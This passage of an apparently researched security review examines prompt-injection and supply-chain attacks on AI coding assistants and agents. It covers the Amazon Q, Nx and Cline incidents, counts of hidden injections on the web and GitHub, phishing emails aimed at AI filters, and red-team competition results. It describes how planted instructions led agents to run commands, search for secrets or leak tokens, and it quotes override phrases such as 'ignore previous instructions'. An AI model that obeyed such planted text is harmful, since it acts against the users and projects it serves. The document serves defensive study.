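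AIShellJack counted an attack as successful if the assistant ran even part of the intended command. Two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and agreed with the program 99.1% of the time, but only 89.6% of the successful attacks had completed the whole action. If the same share held where the success rate was highest, about 75% of the attempted attacks there ran to completion. Some of the commands also resembled ordinary programming work. Cursor followed 91% of instructions to explore the system, for example by listing its settings, but only 56% of instructions to send data out.

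The choice of rule files probably raised the rates more than the scoring did. A rule file gives the assistant instructions, and the study's standard request told the assistant to follow it. The developer had apparently endorsed the file, so obeying it is an easier error to understand than obeying a stranger's email. In a smaller test with 20 instructions, though, the attacks worked at least as often when the request didn't mention the rules, because the assistant found the file anyway.

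The wording mattered much more. The standard version succeeded with 15 of the 20 instructions, while one less insistent version succeeded with none and another with only one. This may help explain why ordinary injections rarely worked against most of the models Ye and colleagues tested. AIShellJack measured its 84% rate using forceful instructions in a trusted kind of file, with approvals switched off and software from mid-2025. That rate doesn't predict how assistants would respond to arbitrary text in a project.

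### Amazon Q: a wiping instruction that failed

Amazon develops Q's extension for VS Code in public on GitHub, where outsiders can propose changes through "pull requests". An Amazon service called CodeBuild automatically built and tested some of these proposals. The attacker used CodeBuild to steal an access token, which works like a password. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, acknowledges in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that this token had inappropriate permissions, which let the attacker add code to the extension. In a second bulletin, AWS (2025) explains that the attacker copied the token from CodeBuild's memory.

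Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* traces what happened next through public GitHub records. The attacker added the code on 13 July 2025 and arranged for it to enter only the version meant for customers, so that Amazon's tests wouldn't reveal it. Amazon unknowingly released it on 17 July in version 1.84.0. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the code called Q's command-line tool with a prompt asking for commands to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources.

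No customer is known to have lost data, but AWS and the cloud-security company Wiz explain this differently. AWS says a syntax error prevented the malicious code from executing. Wiz's report *CodeBreach* says the code did execute on users' machines but failed because of a typo. Both accounts could be true if the extension started running the attacker's code and the error stopped it before Q received the instruction.

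In a statement quoted by SC Media, the hacker gave a third explanation, that the wiper was "designed to be defective" as a warning about Amazon's security. The hacker would have had good reason to say this even if the attack had failed by accident. But 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the first report of the incident, also judged the risk of actual wiping to be low.

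*Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) mentions speculation that the prompt could have put a million developers at risk. That figure is the reported number of Amazon Q users, not the number who installed version 1.84.0. According to Zenity Labs' timeline, Amazon replaced that version after about 31 hours.

Malicious software gave Q the instruction directly, as if the user had typed it, so the attack didn't depend on the kind of prompt injection used in EchoLeak. Software that can start Q can usually delete files itself, so the damage didn't require the AI tool.

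Amazon cancelled the token, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 on 19 July and withdrew the bad version, 1.84.0. It published its first bulletin on the evening of 23 July, hours after 404 Media's story. By then, anyone who still had version 1.84.0 had gone four days without a public warning. In *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, McLaughlin criticised the delay.

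Amazon also changed CodeBuild to protect the tokens in its memory, but the change did not cover one process. In August 2025 Wiz used that gap to take over the repository for one of Amazon's most widely used programming toolkits. Wiz got in because Amazon had left two characters out of a filter controlling whose proposals CodeBuild would build. Amazon's repairs did not involve the AI model. It corrected the filter within 48 hours, extended the memory protection in September, and has since added an option to require approval before CodeBuild builds an outsider's proposal.

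### Nx: a search for secrets with the victims' own AI tools

Nx, a tool for building large software projects, has about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. The packages stayed there for four hours.

Writing for Nx, Strumpflohner (2025) explains in *S1ngularity* that the attackers got in through an automated check of pull-request titles. The check copied each title into a command without making it safe, so GitHub's servers ran any commands the title contained. An old default setting gave the check permission to change the repository, which the attackers used to start Nx's publishing process and steal its npm token. As in SQL injection, an ordinary program treated a stranger's text as a command, and no language model was involved.

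The malicious packages ran a script as soon as a developer installed them. The script collected access tokens and other secrets. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started any it found with approval prompts turned off, and told them to list files that might be sensitive. It then uploaded what it had gathered to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. These attackers used their victims' copies of the AI tools, unlike the extortionist who misused Claude Code directly that summer.

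Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users' secrets became public. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to expose private repositories from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. The two groups of victims probably overlap, since the attackers reached the second with tokens stolen from the first. Wiz counted more than 6,700 exposed repositories, while GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked secrets, counted 10,767.

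GitHub deleted the repositories of stolen secrets, but this did not cancel the tokens in them. More than a day later, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub cancelled the tokens in bulk. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations, and most said they had not heard of the attack before.

GitGuardian found AI tools on about a third of the compromised systems, 366 in all. The AI search produced the list the attackers wanted on only 95 of them (26%). GitGuardian suggests that many tools refused, and some explicitly declined to look for credentials.

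Refusals account for only some of the 74% of systems that produced no list. According to Wiz, Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests, and Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed because it could access only the current project's folder by default. Other attempts failed because the tool had no working login or the account had run out of credit. Even when tools complied, many searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

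Wiz and GitGuardian disagree about how many victims had an AI tool. Wiz estimates about half. It also found leaked files from the AI search for 225 users in a sample of more than a thousand. If half of that sample had an AI tool, the search produced files for up to 45% of them, compared with GitGuardian's 26%. GitGuardian published its figure two days after the attack, so its data may have been less complete.

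The attackers revised their instructions at least twice during the attack. One version claimed that the search was part of an authorised security test, and Wiz found that this wording led to refusals. A similar claim had worked for the extortionist and the spies who misused Claude Code. But they used the claim to support long stretches of apparently professional work, while the Nx script made a single request for a list of a stranger's files.

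The AI tools added little to the theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets among the 20,000 files from the AI search, compared with more than 2,000 secrets in the attack as a whole. The company suggests that attackers might use AI because it is flexible and security software may not recognise it as malware, but it also gives an attack more ways to fail, as it did here.

### Cline: from a bug report to an unauthorised release

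Prompt injection was probably decisive in the attack on Cline, an open-source coding assistant. In December 2025 its developers set up an AI agent to sort the bug reports and other "issues" posted on its GitHub page. The agent used Claude and could run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and its prompt included the issue's title. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes this as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning access to the command line.

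The agent had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a cache with the automated job that published Cline's nightly test releases. GitHub uses such caches to save files from one job and speed up the next. An attacker who controlled the agent could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then replace them with altered ones. The publishing job would load these and run the attacker's code with access to the tokens for releasing Cline.

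The security researcher Adnan Khan worked out this route and tested the first step on his own copy of the project. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, followed the planted instructions in every attempt, but doesn't give the number of attempts. Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not respond to the report, several emails or a message to its chief executive. Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

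Cline then tried to replace its publishing tokens but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 10 February an anonymous emailer told Khan they had working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline assured him it had cancelled every old token. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

The new version, which stayed available for about eight hours, also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. OpenClaw isn't malicious, and the installation didn't start its background service, so the security company Endor Labs rated the impact as low, according to The Hacker News (2026). The potential damage was much greater, because the exposed credentials originally included those for Cline's editor extensions, which have millions of users. Cline successfully replaced those credentials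 and found no unauthorised release of the extensions.

The evidence that the attacker got in through the AI agent is good but not conclusive. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown user had opened the issue on 28 January, and its title contained instructions to the agent that were closely copied from Khan's tests. Khan noticed unusual failures in the nightly publishing job between 31 January and 3 February, which are consistent with an altered cache. However, nobody has published a record of the token leaving Cline's systems. Khan says only that the publisher was "presumably" someone who had exploited the same flaw, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says the exact method of the theft is unconfirmed.

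By Bargury's dates, the malicious issue appeared 12 days before Khan's article was published, so the attacker could not have learned the method from it. Bargury thinks the attacker found the flaw in a public copy of Cline's repository where Khan had tested it. The security company Aikido had also publicly described the same kind of misconfiguration. The attacker may have been a bug hunter, since the same account had tested another company's systems and the final release did little harm. But anyone else could have exploited the flaw during the 39 days when Khan's report went unanswered.

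### Which steps depended on prompt injection

| Step | Amazon Q | Nx | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the project's servers | Ordinary failure: the build service ran an outsider's code | Ordinary failure: a program ran commands from a pull-request title | Prompt injection, probably: the AI agent followed instructions in an issue title |
| Getting the power to publish | Ordinary failure: a stolen token with excessive permissions | Ordinary failure: loose permissions and a stolen npm token | Ordinary failure: a shared cache and a token that Cline failed to cancel |
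| Acting on users' machines | Malicious software called an AI tool, but an error stopped it | Malicious software stole secrets and called AI tools to find more | The package installed OpenClaw, without using an AI tool |

A model that never followed planted instructions would probably have stopped the attack on Cline at the first step, but it would not have changed how the attackers reached Amazon's and Nx's users. Tighter permissions could have limited all three attacks, even if the model did follow such instructions.

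Prompt injection made the attack on Cline easier to start. Khan points out that attackers have usually needed to contribute code or compromise a maintainer to reach a project's build system, but here they only had to post an issue.

Nx and Cline have both stopped using permanent npm tokens. Their releases now rely on a link between npm and each project's publishing process, so there is no permanent token to steal. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News, warns that projects must also disable publishing with the old tokens. Even before the attack, Nx's genuine releases carried a signed record of their origin. The malicious releases lacked this record, but npm still let people install them.

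### Approval prompts and sandboxes

Developers can restrict a coding assistant in two main ways. An approval prompt shows the developer a command and waits for permission to run it. A sandbox limits which files and websites a command can reach, even if the developer has approved it.

Liu and colleagues say developers commonly turn off approval prompts because it makes them more productive, though they give no figure. A single task can require dozens of harmless commands, and a developer who has to approve each one can't leave the assistant to work alone. A strict sandbox may also block the package downloads or database connections that programs often need, and a developer whose tests fail as a result may be tempted to remove the sandbox.

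AIShellJack's results apply directly only to developers who have turned approvals off. If a developer approved one malicious command in ten, an attack with an 84% success rate would work about 8% of the time. But developers can only reject a command they recognise as dangerous. The attack on Cline started with a routine command to install a package, and the harmful code was inside that package. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, Cursor followed planted instructions to write the malicious commands into a program file in 277 of 314 attempts (88%). A developer who later ran the program would also run the attacker's commands, without seeing an approval prompt from the assistant.

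Attackers can also avoid the approval prompt. The Nx script started the AI tools with approvals already disabled, and the Copilot flaw let planted text disable them. Some assistants keep a list of commands that don't need approval, but Cursor versions before 2.3 allowed certain built-in commands even when that list was empty. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges that two of Amazon's assistants could run some commands for searching or displaying files without confirmation, even when the files were malicious.

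Editors also ask developers whether they trust a new project before applying its settings. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in Q's extensions, fixed in June 2026, that let a malicious project run commands once the user said yes. Developers usually have to answer before examining the project, and saying no may prevent them from using the assistant there. Liu and colleagues list a flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2025-65099, that let a project's configuration file run code before the question appeared.

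The Nx attack offers some real-world evidence that limiting file access helps. Restricting Gemini to the project folder stopped the attack in almost as large a share of its runs as refusals did for Claude, and it didn't require the model to recognise the request as malicious. But a sandbox protects only what the agent can't reach from inside it. Although Cline's agent ran in a temporary environment that couldn't change the project's code, the shared cache still gave an attacker a way out.

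Approval prompts couldn't have protected Cline, because its agent ran automatically, with nobody there to answer them. The rule David C recommends, which limits a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, would have worked well. Strangers had no right to run commands on Cline's servers, so an agent reading their issues couldn't have run any either, but it could still have sorted the issues. Cline now says any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no command line. The same restriction would make a developer's own assistant much less useful, because it needs to test the code it writes by running it.

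## Prompt injections counted on the open web and on GitHub

The attack on Cline probably began with an instruction in a public GitHub issue. In 2026 three groups of researchers searched public web pages and GitHub for similar text. They found thousands of instructions meant for AI models, but few were attacks, and no group showed that an attack had succeeded against a real target. Security companies have also found injections in phishing emails but have not confirmed that any succeeded.

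### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and found 27,860 matches. They found another 3,346 through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines.

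Many of the matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked them by hand, grouping nearly identical cases, and confirmed 15,387. They accepted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information a server sends before a page, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. Headers account for about half of the confirmed cases. Among the other matches from Common Crawl, only about 30% were real.

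Only the 12,075 confirmed cases from Common Crawl can be used to calculate a rate, because the researchers searched Censys and Shodan specifically for pages with these phrases. The rate is about 10 injections per million addresses. The cases came from 285 hosts, or one in 87,000 hosts, since a site can repeat the same text on every page. For example, one instruction to tell a story appeared on 1,463 pages across two hosts.

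| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing AI bots, for example by asking them to include a certain word | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, a source or a job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
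| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Some injections had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.

Disruption, which Khodayari and colleagues classify as offensive, may often be self-defence. Site operators wrote about 80% of the Common Crawl injections, and the usual targets were programs that collect web pages in bulk. A publisher who tells such a program to return random numbers may only want it to stop collecting the site's pages. Data theft, the aim of EchoLeak, accounts for fewer than one in 1,000 of the confirmed cases.

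To test whether the injections worked, the researchers picked 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. The models followed the injection in 81 trials (1.6%). Small models that received the page as plain text had the highest rate, at 8%. Larger and commercial models followed 2.4% to 3.4% of injections in that format.

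Plain text is riskier because it removes the clues that an instruction was hidden from human readers. But the low rates for other formats are not all due to models resisting the injections. About a fifth of the trials with a page's full HTML code ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model. Instructions in HTTP headers reached the models in only one of the four formats, so some trials may have contained no instruction to follow. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

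The models had no tools, so the worst they could do was write a bad summary. The 8% therefore measures how often small models are diverted by prompt injections on the web, most of which were not meant to steal from anyone.

### Google's scan of the same archive

In April 2026, Google published a scan of several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each containing 2 to 3 billion pages. Its researchers searched for well-known prompt injection phrases, had Gemini judge whether each passage belonged on its page, and then reviewed the results themselves. As in the other web study, most of the initial matches came from people writing about prompt injection.

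The real injections were mostly pranks, advice on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business in AI search results, and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and some told the assistant to delete the user's files. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and that most of the people who wrote them were experimenting or joking. It found no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

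Google also found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but didn't publish the number of cases. A rise from 25 to 33 cases, for example, would be 32%, and a single new site could cause it. Google expects these attacks to grow in scale and sophistication. It may be right, but two measurements three months apart are weak evidence of a trend.

Injections appeared on only one host in 87,000 in the October 2025 crawl. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered the scan, nevertheless described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents.

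### Hidden text on GitHub

Many software projects run AI agents that read whatever strangers post, whereas a web page may never be read by an agent with any power to act. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), published in November 2026 by two researchers at the security company Radware, counts hidden text aimed at such agents. The researchers collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million. They added about 47.6 million other items, including comments, from a public archive of GitHub activity dating from August 2025 onwards.

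They first searched for phrases, as the web researchers had. In a month of GitHub activity they found 123 candidates, but 116 were false alarms, such as ordinary English or security reports that quoted an attack. They then looked for hidden text. People can write notes in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display on the page but an agent usually receives with the rest of the text.

| Stage | Items remaining |
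|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Those with hidden text, apart from routine software markers | 4,902,477 |
| Those a fast AI model suspected of addressing an AI | 34,448 |
| Those a stronger model kept | 13,141 |
| Those with more than text copied from a project's template | 5,251 |
| Those the researchers confirmed by hand | 2,281 |

Two-thirds of the 2,281 were messages from projects to their own agents. In one project, an agent posts a hidden note claiming a task so that other agents won't take it. Another 374 steered what an AI wrote, often by telling a code reviewer which language to use, and 345 restricted contributors' agents or tried to expose them. Only 43, or one per 3.3 million items, were attacks, which Nakibly and Babo define as attempts to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests.

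The GitHub paper compares its overall rate of 16 per million with "roughly 13 per million" on the web. The web figure wrongly includes the cases from Censys and Shodan, and 10 per million would be a fairer comparison. Neither figure is a rate of attacks, which was about 0.3 per million on GitHub.

### Why the classifiers raised so many false alarms

The most common cause was GitHub's templates. Many projects provide a form for new issues or pull requests, with hidden guidance for whoever fills it in. GitHub copies that guidance into every new item, where it looks as if the item's author had hidden it. Templates accounted for 60% of the cases the stronger model kept. Nakibly and Babo identified these cases by comparing the hidden text with old and new versions of each project's templates.

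The models also lacked information they needed. They were given the title and the hidden text, but not the visible text, the project's code or the author's history. An instruction to skip a check is a setting when a project writes it for its own agent, but may be an attack when a stranger writes it. After the template check, the stronger model had labelled 1,019 items as attacks, and the researchers agreed with only 32. Most of the rest had nothing to do with AI agents, and 101 were projects' messages to their own agents.

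The researchers accepted some false alarms by telling the fast model to flag anything it was unsure about. But even a careful classifier would struggle with attacks this rare. The 987 wrong attack labels amount to one for every 5,000 items with hidden text, while real attacks were much rarer, at one in 114,000.

The models also made the opposite mistake, classifying 11 of the 43 attacks as mere steering. The researchers found these only because they read everything the models hadn't discarded. They couldn't recover any attack that had been discarded.

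### The 43 attacks

Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed an agent that the project itself ran, usually one that sorted new issues, as Cline's did. Nineteen of the 43 were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine mentioned the agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attackers must have studied how the project had set it up.

One of these was in a bug report posted in July 2026 to the project behind Gemini's command-line tool. A human reader would have seen an ordinary complaint about a crash. The hidden text was addressed to the agent that looks for duplicate reports. It contained a fake maintenance procedure and instructions for the agent to copy its access token to a place where it could leak.

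For a project like that, one in 3.3 million is misleading, because most of the 142.7 million items belong to projects that may have no agent to attack. Nakibly and Babo list four attacks on the project between March and August 2026. Judging by GitHub's numbering, people opened at most about 7,300 issues and pull requests there in that time, which makes the rate at least about one in 1,800. That rate isn't typical either, because this is the hardest-hit of the big projects.

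On the other hand, 43 probably overstates the number of serious attackers. One account posted 11 of the attacks on a single day, all in its own repositories, to get visiting agents to follow it and star its projects. Six other attacks sent data to services that security researchers favour for testing. Nakibly and Babo counted these because the services can receive real secrets and the victim can't tell a test from a real attack. Including them is reasonable for measuring threats to a project, but less so for estimating how many criminals are involved.

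The rate of hidden text for AI agents more than doubled over the four months, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and pull requests. The growth came from projects' messages to their own agents. There were 15 attacks in June, including the 11 from one account, and four in September. These counts are too small to show a trend.

Of the 43 attacks, 34 were still intact when the researchers checked on 10 November 2026. Maintainers had closed some of the issues, but closing an issue doesn't delete its text. Only one targeted project had removed the item.

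### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo then gave each attack to five recent models. Each model played the targeted agent, with imitation tools that recorded its commands without running them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never complied, and neither did OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, complied at least partly with eight of the 43 attacks (19%).

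Luna followed four of the eight attacks meant to change an agent's verdict, such as whether an issue had passed a check, and four of the 19 meant to steal secrets. It ignored the 11 nearly identical requests for stars and followers. Without those, it would have followed 25% of the attacks, so the exact percentage depends a good deal on how many times one person posted.

The stronger models resisted partly by not answering. Opus gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and Sonnet gave none to 16. That stops the attack but leaves the issue unsorted, which might be all that some troublemakers want.

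When the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model complied with any of the 43 attacks. This defence is easy to apply, but it would also delete the notes that projects leave for their own agents. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only the hidden text that outsiders write.

The experiment can't show whether any of the attacks worked when someone first posted them. Each model gave only one response to each attack, and the researchers wrote typical instructions for the agents instead of using the projects' own. It is also unclear which models the targeted projects were running. But Luna's result may matter more than the four zeros, because a small, cheap model is the natural choice for an agent that reads every new issue.

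### What the counts miss

All these counts are minimums. The web researchers searched for specific wording, so they would have missed most injections in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar phrases. Nakibly and Babo's method doesn't depend on wording, but it misses visible injections and would have missed the instruction to Cline's agent in the issue's title. Nakibly and Babo also didn't search code or rule files, where Liu and colleagues planted their instructions in the AIShellJack experiments.

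Injections can also disappear before anyone counts them. In January 2026 Khodayari and colleagues rechecked the injections they had found in the ordinary HTML elements of web pages, and about a third were gone. An attacker could put up a page and remove it between two crawls, or show the instructions only to visitors that look like AI agents. Injections that stay up longer are easier to count. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

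Common Crawl leaves out most social media because it skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling. Google says people have seen prompt injections on social media, and it plans a separate study.

The biggest gap in these counts is private mail and documents. An email like the one in EchoLeak would never appear in a crawl of the web. Injections may be more common in private material. Nakibly and Babo cite a study that found them in about 1% of résumés, or 10,000 per million. Job applicants have an obvious motive, and they can reasonably expect an AI to read what they send. The rates from the public web and GitHub are therefore weak evidence of the rate in an inbox.

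### Injections in phishing emails

Companies that filter email can see some of this private material. Their reports contain individual examples more often than rates.

SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an example from 6 September 2025, a fake Booking.com invoice with hidden text telling any language model to classify the message as "benign". The text was aimed at security software, not an office assistant. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections their company, Sublime Security, had been seeing in real attacks were attempts to fool security tools.

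By October 2026 some phishers were also targeting AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an email, analysed by the security company Barracuda, that looked like internal correspondence. The email carried a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. If the assistant followed them, its inbox summary would present the email as genuine or urgent. Later that month Sublime Security reported an invoice-fraud campaign with injections aimed at email agents.

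None of these injections is confirmed to have worked. Barracuda described what its example could do but didn't say how widespread the campaign was. In another post, Sublime Security asked whether hidden text could get a phishing email past an AI filter, and answered, "It depends." Its example contained a copied newsletter rather than instructions, so it wasn't really prompt injection, and Sublime's filter caught it.

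The lack of a confirmed success is only weak evidence that none has happened. A filter company mostly learns about the emails it catches, and an email that fooled the filter would look like any other safe message in its records. The attackers' persistence does not show that the method works either. Adding a hidden paragraph to a phishing email takes almost no effort, and the email can still deceive the human reader if the AI ignores the hidden text.

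Even the companies' raw detections can include messages that aren't prompt injections. While working on protection against prompt injection, Microsoft (2026) found a large phishing campaign that used invisible characters, which researchers had shown could hide instructions for AI models. The messages contained no hidden instructions; the phishers had put the characters inside words such as "funding" so that ordinary email filters wouldn't recognise the words. Detections rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day, according to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026).

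## Where laboratory tests and field attacks differ

Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks on AI agents in about a year of GitHub posts. In one month of 2025, contestants in a public competition carried out more than 62,000 successful attacks on test agents. The contestants had prizes to win, instant feedback and no real victims. Because of differences like these, the success rate in a test is a poor predictor of harm.

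| Case | Unit of attack | Known attempts | What the attacker knew | What failed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 test (laboratory) | One request | 50 requests, with an unpublished number of tries each | The model and its answers | The model's refusals | None |
| AIShellJack (laboratory) | One planted instruction | 314 per test | Everything, because the testers chose it | The assistant's handling of a rule file | None |
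| EchoLeak (demonstration) | One email | Several versions | Copilot's defences, learned by testing | Each layer of defence in turn | None known |
| Gemini invitations (demonstration) | One invitation or email | 14 scenarios, not all carried out | The user's address and how Gemini's agents connect | The limits on what one agent could start | None |
| Storm-2139 (field) | Months of image requests | Thousands of images, and an unknown number of refusals | Stolen keys and wordings that worked | Key security, account checks and content filters | Sexual images of celebrities, and charges to customers |
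| GTG-2002 (field) | A month-long campaign | At least 17 organisations | A cover story that Claude accepted | Claude's judgement of the user, and victims' networks | Data stolen from several organisations |
| GTG-1002 (field) | A campaign of small tasks | About 30 organisations | Much the same cover story | Claude's judgement of the user, and victims' networks | A handful of break-ins |
| Crosetto calls (field) | A series of phone calls | At least 10 people and families | Who was rich, and a recent hostage case | A person's trust | Almost €1 million, nearly all returned |
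| Amazon Q (field) | One altered release | One | A weakness in the build service | The build service and a token's permissions | None known |
| Nx (field) | One set of malicious packages | One, lasting four hours | A weakness in a public workflow | An automated check and a stolen token | Secrets of more than 1,700 users exposed |
| Cline (field) | One GitHub issue, then one release | Unknown | The agent's set-up, visible on GitHub | Probably the agent, then a shared cache and an active token | An unwanted program on users' machines |
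| Hidden text on GitHub (field) | One issue or pull request | 43 | In nine cases, the agent's own tools or output fields | Unknown | None confirmed |

The laboratory tests scored single prompts, but several of the field attacks were long campaigns, which can succeed even when most attempts fail. GTG-1002's operators got into a few networks even though they failed against most of their targets and some of the passwords Claude reported didn't work.

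Attackers in the field usually know less about their targets than testers. Someone who emails hidden instructions to a stranger's Copilot may never learn why the attack failed. Open-source projects are an exception, because they often publish how their agents work. The person who attacked Cline could read the agent's set-up and may have seen Khan's tests of the same flaw.

In every field attack that caused confirmed harm, something besides a model failed, such as the security of a token or a customer's key, or a person's judgment about whom to trust. A test that scores only the model's answers can't measure these failures.

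### The effect of repetition

If each try at an attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 1%, that chance is about 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

If a developer cuts the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That is a serious obstacle for someone who writes each attack by hand, but a small one for someone using a program that can send thousands.

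Tries are often not independent, because the result of one has a bearing on the next. Targets differ in difficulty, for example. If an attack has a 2% chance per try against half of all targets and no chance against the rest, the average is still 1%. But 100 tries at each target will beat only 43% of them, and no number of tries will beat more than half.

Attackers also learn from their failures, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than early ones. In the field, however, a company that notices the first few attempts may ban the account or fix the flaw, making later attempts less likely to succeed.

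Copies of the same model also tend to fail together. Suppose 1,000 people receive the same malicious email, and each person's assistant has a 1% chance of following its instructions. If the outcomes are independent, about 10 people lose data. If the email works on either every copy or none, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 people lose data and a 99% chance that nobody does. The average is 10 victims in both cases, but a mass loss is far more likely in the second. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 assumes the second case when it warns that one such email "compromises every agent that summarizes it". Models' answers vary somewhat from one run to the next, so the real pattern is probably between the two.

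### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The agents used 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and worked with imitation tools in 44 simulated settings. AI judges scored the attempts, and experts from the UK institute and its American counterpart reviewed appeals. The prizes came to $171,800.

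The contestants succeeded more than 62,000 times, in about 3.4% of attempts. The paper also gives an overall rate of 12.7%, calculated by dividing successes by user sessions instead of attempts. The per-session rate was 27.1% for attacks planted in material the agent read and 5.7% for jailbreaks typed into the chat.

Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attack per forbidden behaviour, models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With 10, most models failed on nearly all of them. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, hadn't been in the competition, so the attacks could work on models they weren't written for. But these rates apply to an attacker who already has proven attacks. A contestant's chance of success with a new attempt was closer to 3.4%, and contestants could see at once whether an attempt had worked.

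The competition also gives an example of attackers learning. OpenAI's o3 joined late, after contestants had been practising on other models for weeks. According to the paper, this may have inflated o3's failure rate.

Contestants often forged new system instructions, imitated the model's own reasoning or pretended that a new session had started. The hidden text aimed at Gemini's command-line project in July 2026 also forged system instructions, posing as a maintenance notice. At least some later real attacks therefore resembled the contestants' in style, though the attackers may have learned it from published research.

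A later competition set a harder task: contestants had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and give the user a final answer with no sign of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. That is close to the rate in the first competition, but the models, settings and rules had all changed, so the agents may not have been equally vulnerable.

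Published defences have generally done far worse against attackers who adapt to them than their original tests suggested, according to the research that Maloyan and Namiot reviewed.

### Injection rates in system cards

Developers publish system cards that describe how they tested a new model. Some of Anthropic's now show how the chance that a prompt injection succeeds rises with the number of attempts.

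Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests using 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition, chosen because they worked on many models. An attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one try and 2.0% with 15 tries. Among other companies' models, Muse Spark had the lowest attack success rate within 15 tries, at 16.5%. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

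Anthropic ran this comparison, which its own model won, and has an interest in the result. It tested Claude without extra safeguards and the other models through public services that may have had some, which if anything favoured its rivals. A bigger problem is that the test uses a fixed set of attacks, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

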